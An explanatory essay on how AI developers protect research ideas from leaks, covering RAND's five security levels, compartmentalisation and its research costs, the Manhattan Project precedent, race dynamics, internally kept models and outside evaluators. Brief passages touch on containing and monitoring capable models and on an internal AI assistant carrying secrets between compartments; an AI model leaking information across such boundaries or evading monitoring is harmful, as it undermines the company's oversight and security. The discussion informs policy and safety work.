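A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't do that with its ideas. Researchers need the ideas for their work, so they end up in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways a technique could get out without permission, 38 of which also apply to weights. The other six matter mainly because people can explain an idea or show it to someone.

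A secret is therefore more likely to get out when more people know it. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of giving it away in a year (an invented figure). With ten people, the chance that it gets out that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 people, it is about 63%. A company can try to make each person more careful, or it can tell fewer people.

### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels for insights, each meant to withstand a stronger adversary.

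| Level | Adversary | Examples of protection | How teams share secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Private test models, software that detects intruders | Any employee can look |
| 2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures | Managers tell only the teams that need to know |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Named compartments with technical controls |
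| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, backed by a state | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion, backed by a leading state | Government-style vetting, no remote work | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and, by default, RAND's earlier measures for protecting weights. The protection becomes less certain at higher levels. A company at level 1 can probably stop an amateur, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the strongest states.

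The levels draw on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. Nearly all were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so they were better placed to judge what would stop a spy than how much the measures would harm research.

### How compartments work

From level 2 up, the main protection is compartmentalisation, which limits each employee to the parts of the secret they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team has developed a private training recipe, and Chen wants to know how its efficiency depends on the data.

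With no security rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company encrypts its messages and checks who logs in, but Chen can still open the recipe. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, both projects have codenames, and the summary goes through a channel that records every transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her question goes through an administrator, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device.

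If Chen asked the right question, she probably needs only the summary. But research often depends on noticing something nobody thought to ask about. Someone who knows the data well might see a flaw in the recipe that its inventors missed, but from level 2 upwards she doesn't get the chance.

Dividing secrets among more compartments limits how much one person can leak, but it also makes it harder for teams to work together. If a company divides its secrets equally among ten compartments, one disloyal employee can reveal about a tenth of them. But ten compartments make 45 pairs of teams (10 × 9/2), and any two teams that want to share findings need permission.

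### What the rules do to research

The first two levels cost little, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already have reached them. At level 3, staff can't use their own laptops or memory sticks for research, and software watches for unusual behaviour. Defence contractors already work much like this.

Level 4 restricts employees' private lives. They may work remotely only from approved places, must report certain relationships, and must follow strict rules on foreign travel. The company also reviews what they publish or post online. At level 5, they can't work on the secrets remotely and may have to live on or near the site. Secure buildings and vetting programmes take years to set up, and a company would probably need government help with them.

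Such conditions would make hiring harder. At level 5, the company would share its most sensitive secrets only with people cleared by a single country, which would rule out many foreign researchers. Other researchers would presumably rather work for a rival with an ordinary office, especially if they wanted to give talks about their work.

Compartments can also keep one team from seeing another's failed experiments, so it may repeat them, much as a rival company would.

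AI agents make the problem worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with access to the whole code base could reveal one compartment's secrets to another. A company can restrict what each agent reads, but that makes the agents less useful. At level 4, the company would also ban coding assistants that run outside its own systems. OpenAI or Anthropic could use their own models instead, but a smaller developer might have nothing as good.

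Whether the rules are worthwhile depends on how much they slow research and how many leaks they prevent. If they slow research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose a serious leak would shorten its lead by four months. The rules then make up for the delay only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a leak by at least 30 percentage points (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). A company with a short lead, or with secrets that rivals would soon discover anyway, has less reason to accept the delay.

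RAND's experts mostly agreed that strict security would be expensive but disagreed about whether it was worth it. A company acting in its own interest may choose weaker security than its government would like, because the company bears all the harm from slower research, while a leak to a foreign rival also harms other companies in the same country.

### What developers are known to do

The most detailed public account concerns OpenAI. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarises a Financial Times story, reports that the company tightened its controls and vetted staff more thoroughly, an effort that began before DeepSeek's January 2025 release but sped up after it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless somebody approves a connection, and controls access with biometric checks. It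 also uses "information tenting", which lets employees work on or discuss a project only if the company has admitted them to it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that tents separate teams' code and data as well as their conversations.

OpenAI used tenting for o1, but the press still found out about the project before its launch. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, as one would expect from RAND's account.

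Formal admission to projects resembles RAND's level 3, while biometric entry and isolated networks are level 4 measures. These measures alone don't put OpenAI at level 4, because a company must also meet all the requirements of the lower levels, and an intruder would look for the weakest measure.

Some newer precautions are meant to contain models more than to hide ideas. *OpenAI tightens controls* reports that in 2026 OpenAI introduced isolated testing environments for its more capable models and said it monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic told Axios it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Isolating a model can also help keep spies out. Other known measures are less technical, such as Google DeepMind's paid non-competes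 and its embargo on papers.

### The nuclear precedent

Physicists tried to keep fission research secret before any government required it. In early 1939, soon after German chemists reported that they had split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results that might lead to a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and that spring it published evidence that fission releases several neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Szilard's plan failed because it needed every capable laboratory to agree.

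A second attempt, after war began in Europe, went better. In 1940 American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which could ask authors to delay publication. Enrico Fermi withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would suit a reactor. German physicists got a worse result from impure graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, which never put resources comparable to America's into a bomb.

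In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. AI companies can also reveal what they are working on if they suddenly stop publishing on a subject, although they now publish so little that one more gap might not attract attention.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they be free to discuss problems across teams. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, the project's two most important Soviet spies, worked there. Stricter limits on sharing information might have reduced what Hall could learn, but Fuchs was a theorist working on the central problem and would have needed to know a great deal anyway.

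Fewer than one in 1,000 of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but together they passed on about 10,000 pages. Fuchs and Hall each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first nuclear test in August 1949. Having two sources helped convince Soviet scientists that the design was genuine.

The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to three years in building an atomic bomb. Without it, by his estimate, the American lead would have been six or seven years instead of about four. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks the espionage may not have saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked what the spies sent, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Stolen AI techniques would probably be much quicker to check, because a rival could often test one in a small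 training run.

American officials also published a good deal about the project. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, they released the Smyth Report, an outline of how the project had worked. They thought the public should know about the bomb, and they wanted to make clear what former employees could discuss. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide, and spies supplied some of what it left out.

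### Where the comparison fails

Groves ran a single wartime project with one customer, while several companies now develop leading AI models. If six companies know a technique and each has an 80% chance of keeping it secret for a year, the chance that all six do is only 26% (0.8⁶). Any company can also decide to publish, as Joliot-Curie did.

AI companies such as OpenAI have to sell access to their models, which rivals can then study, whereas the Manhattan Project could hide the atomic bomb until August 1945. AI engineers in California can also usually leave to join a competitor, an option Los Alamos physicists didn't have.

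The secrets also differ in how long they last. The plutonium design was still worth copying four years after the first American test, but some AI techniques stay secret for only weeks. Permanent secrecy rules make less sense for an idea that will soon be common knowledge, although a company may not know in advance which ideas will spread that quickly.

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds better for how ideas can make up for scarce materials. The United States and Britain tried to control the world's supply of good uranium ore. The plutonium bomb design helped the Soviet Union get around this, because its poorer ore was adequate for making plutonium. Similarly, a technique that saves computing power could help a country that can't buy enough chips.

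### Would a lead buy caution?

People who favour secrecy on safety grounds argue that a lead gives a developer time to test a model before releasing it. A company that is six months ahead could hold a model back for three months of tests and still release it first. If a leak had cut its lead to one month, the same delay would probably let a competitor release first.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this trade-off mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, each team can gain speed by giving up safety. The danger grows when the teams' abilities are close together and when they strongly dislike a rival winning. It also grows when they know more about one another's abilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to give up safety to catch up.

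However, it can be dangerous for a company not to know how far ahead it is, because it can't deliberately use a lead to slow down if it doesn't know it has one. If it thinks its lead is equally likely to be zero or six months, it will see a 50% chance that a three-month delay would lose it first place, and it may decide to hurry. A lead also gives a company time to be cautious but doesn't make caution likely, since the company might use the time to build a stronger model instead.

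A company could keep its training recipe secret and still disclose its progress, for example by publishing how capable its best internal model is. Rivals would be hard to convince, because the company might exaggerate the model's abilities to impress investors or understate them to avoid attention from regulators.

Secrecy can also slow the spread of a technique that makes models more dangerous, but it hides the danger from outsiders. If the press hadn't revealed that Astra used looping, rivals would have had less reason to copy the design, and nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask about the risk.

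### Safety knowledge behind the same walls

Dividing a project into compartments can keep a warning from the people who need it. During the Manhattan Project, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know that enriched uranium is dangerous in much smaller amounts when water is present. The way they stored it could have led to a fatal accident. Los Alamos sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger, and he recalled that the army had at first wanted to tell the workers nothing.

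AI companies could face similar choices, because publishing a safety method may reveal something about the model it protects. A developer that learned to monitor a looped model well might not be able to explain how without describing the loop. If the developer kept the method secret, rivals that had adopted looping would lack the safety method they most needed. Safety research that doesn't depend on a company's private designs is easier to publish, but it may be less useful for the newest models.

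Rules against spies can also shield a project from legitimate oversight. The historian Alex Wellerstein found that Groves's security system was meant partly to keep Congress from learning about the project. Groves was more successful at that than at stopping Soviet spies. AI companies may not intend to avoid oversight, but when few employees can enter a compartment, few could notice a dangerous decision there and report it. RAND includes whistleblower protection at level 2.

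### Models that stay inside the company

A company can go further and keep the model itself from the public. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six thought it was more complicated, for example because companies differ.

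Interviewees in 12 of the 25 conversations mentioned wanting to keep an advantage over competitors. In ten, they mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't also run research agents. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Interviewees in ten conversations pointed to financial pressure in the opposite direction, because companies need revenue to attract investors. Three interviewees doubted that companies could keep such an advantage secret for long.

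Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, so the percentages aren't an estimate of what the whole field thinks. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Almost all interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, but they disagreed about fixed limits on what AI may do.

So far, companies have responded to both pressures by selling some strong models while keeping more powerful ones for themselves. Mills, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had much more powerful models than any they had released. Some employees wanted to reserve future leading models for internal use because they didn't think the companies could release them safely. Others wanted to stop training new ones.

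In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's study of Anthropic to measure the gap between the company's internal and public models. The gap averaged about five points on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. That is roughly four months of progress if the index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Rivals who judge Anthropic by its public models will either underestimate it by about that much or guess at a larger gap and race harder.

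Brinton proposes that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. This would show everyone how far AI had advanced, and a company could no longer treat a model as too dangerous for customers but safe enough to help build its successor. The obvious objection is that the rule rewards early release, because a company that wanted to use a strong new model would have to make it available to the public, including criminals.

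Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. Bengio and Stix (2025) argue in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that such private development seriously threatens society.

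Outsiders also lose a source of evidence when a company doesn't release a model. One of the main conclusions of a risk report that Anthropic published in February was that there was very little risk of catastrophe from automated AI research. In its review of the report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR became less worried partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had since been in public use without reports of the abilities that would have caused concern, a record that an internal model would not have.

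### Letting in outsiders without publishing

Independent evaluators could inspect secret models and tell the public what they find without revealing the techniques. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, but each company could decide which of its private evidence METR published. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies were close to an agreement to test each other's AI. Rival developers are capable testers, but they are also the people a company most wants to hide its methods from.

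Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that evaluators should be independent. But both companies had privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

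The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely. But evaluators might speak less freely in front of a company employee, and those who see only one company can't easily tell whether its rivals are taking the same risks.
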